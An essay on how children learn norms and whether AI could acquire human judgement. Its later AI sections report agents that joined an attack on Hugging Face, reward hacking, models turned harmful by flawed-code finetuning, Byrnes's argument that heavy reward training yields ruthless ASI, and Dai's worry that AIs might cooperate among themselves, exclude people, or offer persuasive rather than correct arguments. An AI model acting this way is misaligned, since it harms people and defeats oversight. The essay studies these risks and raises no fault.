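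Some psychologists think people believe whatever they hear and reject it only afterwards. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed adults supposed facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then told them whether each was true. People who were distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues object that nobody had any reason to care about these statements. Other researchers found no automatic belief when they used claims with more obvious consequences, such as "Patrick is a good father". This is a good reply to Gilbert, but it doesn't show that vigilance evolved biologically, which Sperber and colleagues also propose.

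### Signals that a lesson is general

A child who trusts a speaker still has to work out whether a lesson is about one thing, as in "the soup is hot", or a whole kind of thing, as in "stoves are hot". The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely proposed in their theory of natural pedagogy that infants are born prepared to recognise general lessons. As *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy* (Mattos and Hinzen, 2015) summarises the theory, infants take signals such as eye contact to mean that someone is addressing them, expect that person to refer to something, and tend to assume that the information applies to the whole kind. If this is right, a single demonstration can teach a child as much as many separate examples.

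*Social cognition* describes an experiment in which an adult turned on a light by touching a box with their head. Infants quickly learned to do the same if the adult had first made eye contact with them, but hardly any did if the adult had not.

However, eye contact may do no more than attract attention. Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, found that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object both after eye contact and after the adult looked down and shivered. They conclude that a central part of the theory is false. *The cultural evolution of teaching* adds that infants don't consistently prefer direct eye contact to an averted gaze. These findings undermine the claim that such signals are special, but an experiment on where infants look can't show whether they treat what they learn as general.

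### Protesting at a puppet's mistakes

Children also have to learn what people ought to do. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds simple games with invented names. In one, called "daxing", the player used a bat to push a block across a board into a gutter. The experimenter also tilted the board so that the block slid in, and presented this as a mistake. A puppet called Max then said he was going to dax, and tilted the board. In the control condition, the experimenter had presented both actions as equally acceptable, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something.

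Three-year-olds often corrected Max when he broke a rule, with remarks such as "It does not go like this!", but rarely when he did the same thing in the control condition. Two-year-olds seldom talked about right and wrong ways of playing, but they too objected more when Max broke a rule.

In a second study, another 24 three-year-olds learned a game with building blocks. Max always built with the blocks instead of playing the game. The children protested if he had said he would join the game, but mostly left him alone if he had said he would rather build. Only his announcement differed, so a dislike of building can't explain the difference in their reactions. Twenty-four two-year-olds showed a similar pattern with simpler games.

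Rakoczy and colleagues conclude that even very young children have some grasp of rules that make an action right in one context and wrong in another. Heyes (2023) argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that ordinary reward learning could produce the same protests. Adults have often rewarded children for copying them, and unexpected events tend to feel unpleasant. A child who objects to an unfamiliar action may also get a smile from a watching adult. This explanation can even cover the second study, if the word "dax" led the children to expect one set of moves and Max made another.

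*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* objects that the rules that define a game are not social norms, so a child who knows the rules of daxing may know little about how to treat people. But according to *The emergence of human prosociality*, three-year-olds also protest when someone destroys another person's property.

Knowing a norm doesn't guarantee following it. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, found that children aged three to eight said they should share equally, but only the seven- and eight-year-olds did. The younger children correctly predicted that they would favour themselves, so they weren't failing to carry out a generous plan.

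### Copying pointless steps

Children also copy actions that have no apparent use. In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot such actions. An experimenter would tap a jar with a feather, unscrew the lid and take out a toy dinosaur, then praise the children for saying that the feather was unnecessary. Next, he took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, mostly transparent puzzle, again adding useless steps, and left each child alone to try it.

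The children copied the useless steps anyway. Their odds of performing the useless step were 147 times higher on one puzzle, 22 times higher on another and 5 times higher on the third than the odds for 62 children who had seen no demonstration.

The experimenter then pretended that the study was over and asked the children to help him by quickly checking whether the turtles were back in place. Copying fell on one puzzle but did not fall reliably on the other two. Even on the puzzle where it fell, it remained well above the level without a demonstration. In a further experiment with 29 new children, a warning to ignore anything "silly and extra" made no reliable difference.

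Lyons and colleagues conclude that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as necessary causes of the result. Others think that children copy to please the adult, or because they take the demonstration to be the proper way to do the task. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (2014), Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton gave 94 children aged five to eight a similar task with familiar objects. The children were more likely to copy steps they rated as irrational, which is hard to explain if they thought those steps were necessary. However, Lyons and colleagues meant their explanation for younger children and unfamiliar objects.

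Approval can't fully explain why people copy useless steps, and several causes probably contribute. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had a researcher, posing as a visitor, open it using some useless steps. Most of the children and adults who watched copied all of those steps, although nobody was teaching them or pressing them to copy. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* notes that other apes seem to lack this habit altogether. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans leave out steps they can see are irrelevant.

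### Inborn drives and inherited customs

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives a reason why such copying could be useful. Some Amazonian peoples spend days scraping, grating, washing and boiling bitter manioc, a root that can release cyanide. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but eating the root prepared this way could slowly poison people over many years. Someone learning by trial and error would therefore tend to skip the other steps, while someone who copied every step would stay healthy without knowing why.

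In explanations like Henrich's, people have inborn drives to copy others, win approval and fit in, while culture supplies the content, such as how to prepare manioc or whom to marry. The drives and the culture can reinforce each other. If groups punish people who break their customs, natural selection may favour those who learn customs easily.

Researchers disagree about how much of the ability to learn norms is inborn. The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people inherit mechanisms specifically for detecting and storing norms, and others that motivate people to enforce them. Heyes thinks that people inherit only general learning abilities, along with a stronger response to social rewards. On this view, children learn from other people's talk both which rules to follow and how to think in terms of rules.

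Heyes cites studies in which adults rated faces or music and then learned whether other people agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. This is good evidence that fitting in works as a reward, but it doesn't show whether people are born wanting to fit in or learn to want it after years of earning smiles for it, since the brain response might be the same in either case.

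Evidence from infants is also hard to interpret. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, measured how much 11-month-olds' pupils widened, a sign of surprise. The infants seemed surprised when others rejected an individual who behaved like everyone else, or accepted one who behaved differently. They were very young, but 11 months is long enough to learn a good deal. It would be unethical to raise children without approval to see what they would do, but Heyes suggests comparing children, societies and species that have had different opportunities to learn.

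Neither explanation implies that what people learn to approve of is good. Heyes describes an experiment in which children aged 4 to 13 heard that a certain kind of music was common in a group. They then disapproved of a member who listened to something else, saying things like "that's not allowed". The children had concluded what people ought to do from what people do, and Hume said that conclusion does not follow.

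### Wittgenstein's pupil and Kripke's community

Some philosophers argue that we need other people for there to be a correct answer at all, not only to help us learn it. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raises the problem with the example of a pupil learning to count in twos. When told to add 2 each time, the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8, and the teacher checks the pupil's work on numbers up to 1,000. Asked to continue, the pupil writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists that this is going on in the same way.

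The pupil may have understood the order as "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, 6 up to 3,000 and so on". That rule fits every example so far. The teacher could add an explanation, but the pupil could misunderstand it in the same way. The teacher meant 1,002 to follow 1,000, but probably never thought about that step.

Saul Kripke developed the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", defined as:

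x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Under that rule, the answer is 5. Your past sums can't refute the sceptic, because they fit both rules. Your tendency to answer 125 can't refute the sceptic either. People also tend to make mistakes, so what someone would answer is different from what they should answer.

Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, replies that no fact about one person considered alone settles what that person means. We say that someone means addition when their answers agree often enough with those the rest of us would give. If a grocer answered 5 when everyone else expected 125, we would soon stop saying that the grocer meant addition. This describes fairly well how people teach and correct one another.

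Simon Blackburn objected in "The Individual Strikes Back" (1984) that the sceptic's challenge applies to a community as much as to an individual. A community has also worked out only a finite number of sums, so the sceptic can ask whether everyone has always meant "quus". And if agreement made an answer correct, a community could never be wrong together about a sum, but it surely could be if everyone forgot to carry a digit. Kripke can reply that he was describing when we are entitled to say that someone follows a rule, not defining the correct answer as the one most people give. That avoids the objection about shared mistakes but doesn't explain what makes 125 correct.

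Wittgenstein wrote that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that this grasp shows in what we do. Many readers think this rejects the sceptic's starting assumption that following a rule requires interpreting it. Someone trained to count does not choose among possible meanings of "+2" at each step. This describes ordinary counting fairly, but it is less clear that it answers the sceptic.

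### Davidson's triangle

Donald Davidson reached a similar conclusion with a different argument, in essays including "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (1991). He argued that having a belief requires some idea that the belief could be false. He then asked what could give a creature that idea.

Suppose a lone animal responds whenever a lion appears. Light travels from the lion to its eyes, and signals travel from there to its brain, so its response could be about the lion, the light or the signals. If a second creature responds to the same lion, and each notices the other's response, the two lines of cause and effect meet at the lion, which gives them a shared object to respond to. If one responds and the other doesn't, the difference also makes it possible to think that one of them is wrong. Davidson called this *triangulation*, and believed that full thought required the two to communicate in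 language.

Koenig and Harris's experiment has almost this form, with two speakers who disagree about the name of a shared object. But it shows only that children can use such disagreements, not that the idea of error depends on them. A lone animal might expect a berry to be sweet, bite it and find it bitter, so an expectation can fail without a second creature.

Davidson would answer that the animal has changed its behaviour without thinking that its earlier belief was false. That distinction is reasonable, since a thermostat also adjusts when the temperature is wrong. But there seem to be stages between adjusting and having a full concept of error. Three-year-olds, for example, can prefer knowledgeable speakers while they still struggle to understand false beliefs. Davidson makes a good case that conversation helps people develop a clear idea of objective truth, but a weaker one that a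 solitary creature could have no such idea.

### McDowell on upbringing

John McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994) applies a related idea to values. A dog can learn to avoid the sofa because its owner scolds it, but a person can also stay off because the sofa belongs to someone else, and can explain or reconsider that reason. McDowell calls this ability living in the "space of reasons", a phrase he takes from Wilfrid Sellars. He thinks children enter this space through upbringing, above all by learning a language. In his view, upbringing gives them a "second nature", a set of habits that lets them recognise reasons that already existed, such as someone's pain being a reason to help.

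Seeing someone's pain as a reason to help explains why a child would keep helping when nobody is watching, whereas a child who helps only for praise should stop. This view also fits Heyes's account, in which children gradually learn to think about rules through other people's comments on behaviour. Many such comments now also exist as text that a machine could learn from.

But a bad upbringing can feel as convincing as a good one. Someone raised in a slaveholding family might think they saw good reasons for slavery. McDowell accepts that nobody can step completely outside their upbringing to test it. He borrows Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must repair their ship at sea, replacing one plank while standing on others. This is a plausible description of moral criticism, but it doesn't explain how to identify which moral beliefs are mistaken.

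### Criticising what one was taught

People sometimes find out that a custom they accept is cruel. Some cruel customs rest on factual claims that evidence can disprove, such as that a group of people is less intelligent or feels less pain. People can also learn, by traveling or reading, that other societies manage without a practice they thought was necessary. Victims can describe what a custom does to them, and listeners can judge whether they have any reason to lie.

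Young children show some independence from authority. *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds* reports that they think hitting is wrong even in a story where an adult has allowed it. In the study's own experiment, which used dolls, an adult sometimes demonstrated punishing a character who had done nothing antisocial. The four-year-olds usually punished the antisocial character instead, despite their strong tendency to copy. This doesn't show that their judgement was inborn. By the age of four, most children have often heard that hitting is wrong, and they may have relied on that lesson when they rejected the adult's example.

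Adults can do the same when their beliefs conflict. Someone may have learned both that causing needless pain is wrong and that a certain group doesn't matter. They could resolve the conflict by starting to care about the group, or by deciding that pain matters only in some people. Sympathy for someone in the group may make them more likely to care, but an upbringing can also teach people to suppress that sympathy.

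## Whether an AI could acquire that judgement

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing proposed building a machine with the mind of a child and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that a machine like it would be fairly easy to build and could learn the rest through teaching. People who expect machines to acquire human judgement still disagree about how much must be built in and what the teaching must include.

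### Turing's child machine

Turing's machine would learn from rewards and punishments, much as today's reinforcement learning agents do. He built a simple version and taught it a few things, but did not consider the experiment a real success.

Turing also thought that rewards could be only part of an education, because they carry little information. A reward that is either given or withheld conveys at most the answer to one yes-or-no question. He imagined a child who has to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. Suppose a poem has 250 words and each could be any of 1,000. Picking one word out of 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no answers, so learning the whole poem would take about 2,500.

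Turing therefore wanted "unemotional" channels as well, such as a language in which the teacher could give orders. The teacher would use rewards to train the machine to obey, and orders to tell it what to do. Pretraining gives language models such a channel, since a model can read the poem instead of guessing it. But a machine that obeys its teacher may not share the teacher's values, and Turing's proposal does not explain how it would come to share them.

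### Testing whether the Earth is flat

The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* (2026) reports that Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge, and that he wants to build a system that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In an April 2026 interview with WIRED, he gave the example of a world where everyone believes the Earth is flat. A language model trained on that world's writing would repeat the mistake, but a system that could run its own experiments could discover the truth.

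A system could work out the curve of the Earth by measuring the shadows that sticks of equal height cast at the same moment in several distant cities. The shadows would differ in length, whereas they would all be equal if the Earth were flat and the Sun very far away. Human history also supports Silver. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), Byrnes points out that people invented language, science and industry without training data from outside.

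Observation can correct a prediction because both concern the same thing. If the system predicts equal shadows and measures unequal ones, it knows that its prediction was wrong and by how much. An aim is different. In standard decision theory, an agent chooses the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o), summed over the possible outcomes o

P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after action a, and u(o) is how much the agent values that outcome. Observations change the probabilities, but no measurement can show that u is wrong.

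For example, suppose two agents each run a farm and can choose a cheap fertiliser that brings a profit of 10 or an expensive one that brings 8. Both discover that the cheap one kills 100 fish in a nearby river. The first agent values only profit, so it keeps using the cheap fertiliser. The second subtracts 0.1 for each dead fish, which lowers the value of the cheap fertiliser to 0, so it switches. Both agents learned the same fact, but only the one that already cared about fish changed its plans.

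Byrnes makes a similar point about AlphaZero in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025). If its programmers had given it −1 for winning and +1 for losing, it would have become extremely good at losing. It would have learned the same rules, but it would not have learned that people usually play to win, however many games it played.

Experience can still correct an aim that serves a deeper one. Someone who pursues money to be happy may get rich, find they are miserable and change their aim, but only because they already cared about happiness.

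Silver and Sutton can correctly reply that an agent's experience includes people, whose reactions show what they value, and their proposal uses those reactions to adjust the reward. But people designed the reward function around those reactions, so the agent's aims don't come from experience alone. Even the flat-Earth example depends on what the agent is rewarded for. If people who believed in a flat Earth rated its answers, an agent could measure the Earth's curvature correctly and still learn to tell them that the Earth is flat.

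### The man in the ice-cream queue

Byrnes describes someone watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that he gets it after a few minutes and that nobody minds. These facts give the observer a reason to join the queue only if the observer already likes ice cream. Knowing what Ahmed thinks and feels doesn't change this, since hunters and soldiers also use their understanding of other minds to kill.

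Most people react differently because they want to fit in for its own sake. If they admire Ahmed, seeing him in the queue makes joining it more attractive. Byrnes believes this motive comes from an inborn part of the brain's reward system, which he calls "Approval Reward" in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). You feel good when someone paying attention to you looks pleased, and bad when they look displeased. Imagining their reaction has a similar but weaker effect, so people can take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching.

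The same mechanism helps people carry out long plans. Byrnes thinks that someone who saves for three months to buy a car usually gets a reward straight away, by feeling proud of the plan and telling friends about it, even though they seem to be accepting discomfort now for a reward later.

An engineer could not easily reproduce this by secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, because Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be *noticed* following them. Punishing lies has the same problem. In practice, a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, because a reward function can respond only to the lies it detects.

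One possible solution is to make the reward depend on what the agent is thinking as well as what it does. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes illustrates this with the fear of spiders. People who see a spider stay frightened when they close their eyes, which he attributes to the resemblance between knowing that a spider is nearby and seeing one. If their brains punished them only for seeing it, they could feel better by closing their eyes. A friend's suffering can be painful in the same way, even when the friend is far away.

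A machine with such a reward would need a component that recognises the right thoughts from the machine's internal activity. Byrnes has not worked out how to build one. He is optimistic that a suitable reward function exists because people also learn through rewards and some of them are kind, but he accepts that one may not exist.

One objection is that upbringing and institutions may matter more than the inborn reward. Byrnes contrasted a person, who can learn to drive in about a week, with self-driving cars, which took experts 15 years and $5 billion to develop. Commenters on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* replied that a person learning to drive has already spent years moving around and watching traffic, and uses roads that people have redesigned for human drivers for over a century. Human decency could likewise depend heavily on parents, laws and the need to keep a good reputation.

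This objection weakens the hope that the right reward function would be enough. Byrnes concedes that a very abnormal upbringing, such as a feral child's, makes a difference. But the objection doesn't show that a machine could do without drives like the desire for approval, because a child who didn't care about approval at all would learn much less from praise and blame. Even Heyes, who thinks people inherit far less than Byrnes believes, counts a stronger response to social rewards among the things they inherit.

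A more serious problem is that wanting approval doesn't make people good, since it gives them a reason to adopt the values of whoever they admire, even slaveholders. A commenter on Byrnes's critique asked why people who want approval don't just form groups and admire one another all day. Byrnes suggested that admiration soon stops feeling rewarding when it comes from someone who will always give it, but said he didn't understand human social instincts well enough to be sure.

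### Agents that learn from one another

Researchers have trained agents to learn from others without giving them human examples. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) put agents in simulated landscapes full of obstacles and coloured spheres. An agent earned points by visiting the spheres in the right order, which it didn't know. During training, a computer-controlled expert that knew the order was sometimes present and sometimes disappeared.

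The agents learned to follow the expert, remember its route and repeat it alone. They could then do the same with a human player in landscapes they had never seen, although their training had included no recordings of people. Four things made this possible: a memory, an expert that was present only some of the time, an extra training task that made agents attend to the expert's position, and landscapes that varied more as the agents improved.

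The experiment is good evidence that ordinary reward can produce imitation when imitating leads to more reward. This fits Heyes's view that children don't need an inborn mechanism specifically for norms. But the agents resemble Byrnes's observer who already likes ice cream. They copied the route because it led to points, and the researchers had decided what earned points. The experiment gave the agents no reason to consider whether the route was worth following.

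Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied shared habits in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. They put language models in groups, beginning with 24 agents, and repeatedly paired them at random. Each member of a pair chose a letter from a list, and both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own recent rounds and wasn't told it belonged to a larger group.

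The groups nevertheless settled on a single letter. Some letters won more often than others, even when the models had shown no initial preference for them. A small number of agents that always chose a different letter could also make the whole group switch, if there were enough of them.

These conventions resemble driving on the left, which is useful only because everyone else does it. No letter was better than another, so the groups couldn't choose badly. The stubborn minorities succeeded by persisting. Because points depended only on agreement, the groups might settle on a harmful rule in the same way. The experiment didn't test whether agents would object when others broke the convention, as Rakoczy's three-year-olds did. The models had also learned from human text, so they weren't starting a culture from nothing.

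### Judgement inherited from human text

Byrnes's argument about the queue applies less well to language models, which can pick up kind habits from kind people's writing without first wanting to fit in. During pretraining, a model that sees a person write a word becomes more likely to write that word itself. Byrnes calls this a magical transmutation of observation into behaviour, and thinks nothing like it happens in people. Someone who watches a skateboarder doesn't automatically start skateboarding, and may avoid it if they despise the skateboarder.

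Some evidence suggests that models acquire moral judgement this way. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice on moral dilemmas with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's newspaper column. American readers rated the model's advice as slightly more moral and trustworthy. However, readers may prefer fluent, agreeable advice, and the study couldn't show what the model would do if it had to act on its own advice.

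Joe Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025) gives another reason for moderate optimism. Carlsmith accepts that unfamiliar motives make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict, but he takes some comfort from how well current systems behave in situations they weren't trained on. If strange motives produce that good behaviour, an AI may not need a human mind to be safe.

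Other experiments suggest that the inherited judgement is easy to disturb. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples said they wanted the flawed code for a security class.

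This training used examples instead of rewards, but Anthropic's experiment on cheating found that reward training could have a similar effect. Giving the model permission to cheat greatly reduced that effect. With both kinds of training, the model seems to have learned something about what kind of character it was. That suggests it had absorbed human ideas about good and bad character, and that training could push it towards bad character.

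The attack on Hugging Face is more worrying because nobody had set out to make those models misbehave. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway, so their judgement no longer reliably restrained them.

Byrnes predicts that much heavier reward training would remove this restraint. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that an AI can achieve impressive things either by imitating people or by searching for actions that bring about a desired result. An AI that imitates people picks up their restraint, but he thinks it can't get far beyond what they already know. An AI that searches for actions can, but it treats people's wishes as obstacles unless the desired result includes them.

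In a comment below that essay, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years so that they develop new sciences as humanity did. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks their errors would build up if they kept whatever seemed right. If they instead tested ideas and kept whatever worked, their ideas would be shaped less by the original human text and more by those tests with each century.

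A commenter objected that people also judge ideas by results, but social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless, so a model that imitated people well enough might reproduce those instincts along with their inventiveness. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate someone before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning process well enough to use it on a subject missing from their training text.

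The box is a thought experiment, and researchers have no results from anything like it. Byrnes's argument also relies on his claim that language models get almost all their abilities from pretraining. The commenter thought this claim was becoming less certain as companies use more reinforcement learning. If models now get more of their abilities from rewards, imitation explains less of what they can do, but their current behaviour also becomes better evidence about the effects of reward training. Byrnes says in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that he doesn't know whether language models would keep behaving like humans as they become more powerful.

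The evidence so far suggests that models acquire a good deal of human judgement from text, and that reward training can weaken its influence on their behaviour. The size of this effect depends on what the training rewards and how the task is described.

A model that gets its judgement this way learns it from people's writing, which shows them arguing, apologising, praising and condemning, so Silver's objection applies again. A model trained on the writing of a slaveholding society would probably inherit its excuses for slavery, though it might also inherit the arguments of the people who opposed it.

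### Having a stake in the result

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith thinks that all of these systems lack *judgement*. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguishes it from *reckoning*, which is calculation of any kind, including what neural networks do. Someone with judgement understands that their ideas are about a world that exists independently of them, cares whether those ideas are right, and takes responsibility for acting on them. Smith draws on the philosopher John Haugeland, who complained that computers "don't give a damn".

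The cleaning robot whose reward depends on a number in a computer may find out how to raise the number if it can only reckon. With judgement, it would treat the number as evidence about the floor, and would look at the floor if the number seemed wrong. A lack of judgement describes well what went wrong in many cases of reward hacking. The agents that attacked Hugging Face already had enough calculating ability, and more of it would probably have made them better at attacking.

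Having a stake is hard to define. It could mean behaving in certain ways, such as checking for one's own mistakes and giving up a reward to get the right answer. Researchers could then test for that behaviour and try to train it, and Smith would need to explain why enough reckoning of the right kind couldn't produce it. Having a stake could also mean that the system itself can be harmed. But a doctor doesn't need to be at risk from a disease to diagnose it, and a judge with something to gain from a case has to withdraw from it.

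Smith can answer that the doctor and the judge do have a stake, because they care about the patient and about justice. That seems to be the kind of stake judgement needs. Smith doesn't claim that only human beings could have it, but he describes what a machine would need without explaining how to build or train one that has it. Caring deeply about the world also doesn't guarantee good values, since many fanatics care sincerely and still have bad ones.

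### Whether there are moral truths to find

So far, the agent has had to get its values from inborn drives, a reward or other people. Moral realists believe that there are also moral facts for it to learn from. They hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, just as the Earth would be round even if everyone believed it was flat.

In the comments on Byrnes's critique, Wei Dai, who has written about the foundations of ethics, considers what would follow if moral realism is right. An AI's social instincts would matter less than its ability to find moral truths and be motivated by them. An AI with that ability could improve on human morality, whereas one built around human instincts might keep our prejudices. Realism also fits how people talk about moral progress, since those who stopped defending slavery usually thought they had discovered a mistake, not that their tastes had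 changed.

Byrnes answers that when people do ethics well, all the facts come from observation and reasoning, and every "ought" comes from social and moral instincts. If that process can lead people somewhere good, it could do the same for an AI with similar reasoning and instincts. Programmers might even be able to turn down the AI's desire for status. He thinks that if the process can't lead anywhere good, no other plan will work either.

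Dai was not persuaded. He suggested that after long reflection, people and AIs might both decide to be selfish but to cooperate with anyone powerful enough to be useful. The AIs would then cooperate with each other and have no reason to include people. He also worried that an AI might learn to produce philosophical arguments that people find convincing instead of correct ones, much as RLHF taught models to win over human judges. Dai is unsure whether moral realism is true. He would prefer to wait until philosophers settle the question or to find a plan that works either way.

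Even if moral truths exist, it is hard to see how to train an AI to find them. Running a program can show whether it works, and measuring a shadow can settle a claim about its length, but no known procedure checks moral claims like this. An AI could look for contradictions among its moral beliefs, but a consistent set of beliefs can still be monstrous. A proof checker could confirm that a conclusion follows from certain moral principles, but someone would have to supply the principles. Realists often answer that firm judgements about clear cases, such as the wrongness of torturing someone for fun, can serve as observations. But an AI would still need a source for those judgements, and the obvious source is people.

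The AI would also have to care about what it found. An agent might establish beyond doubt that cruelty is wrong and still have no motivation to avoid it. Some philosophers think this is impossible, because anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must feel at least some reluctance to do it. Psychopaths seem to be counterexamples, because some can say which acts are wrong but feel no reluctance to do them. The usual reply is that they are only repeating what other people call wrong, and an AI trained on human text could do that too.
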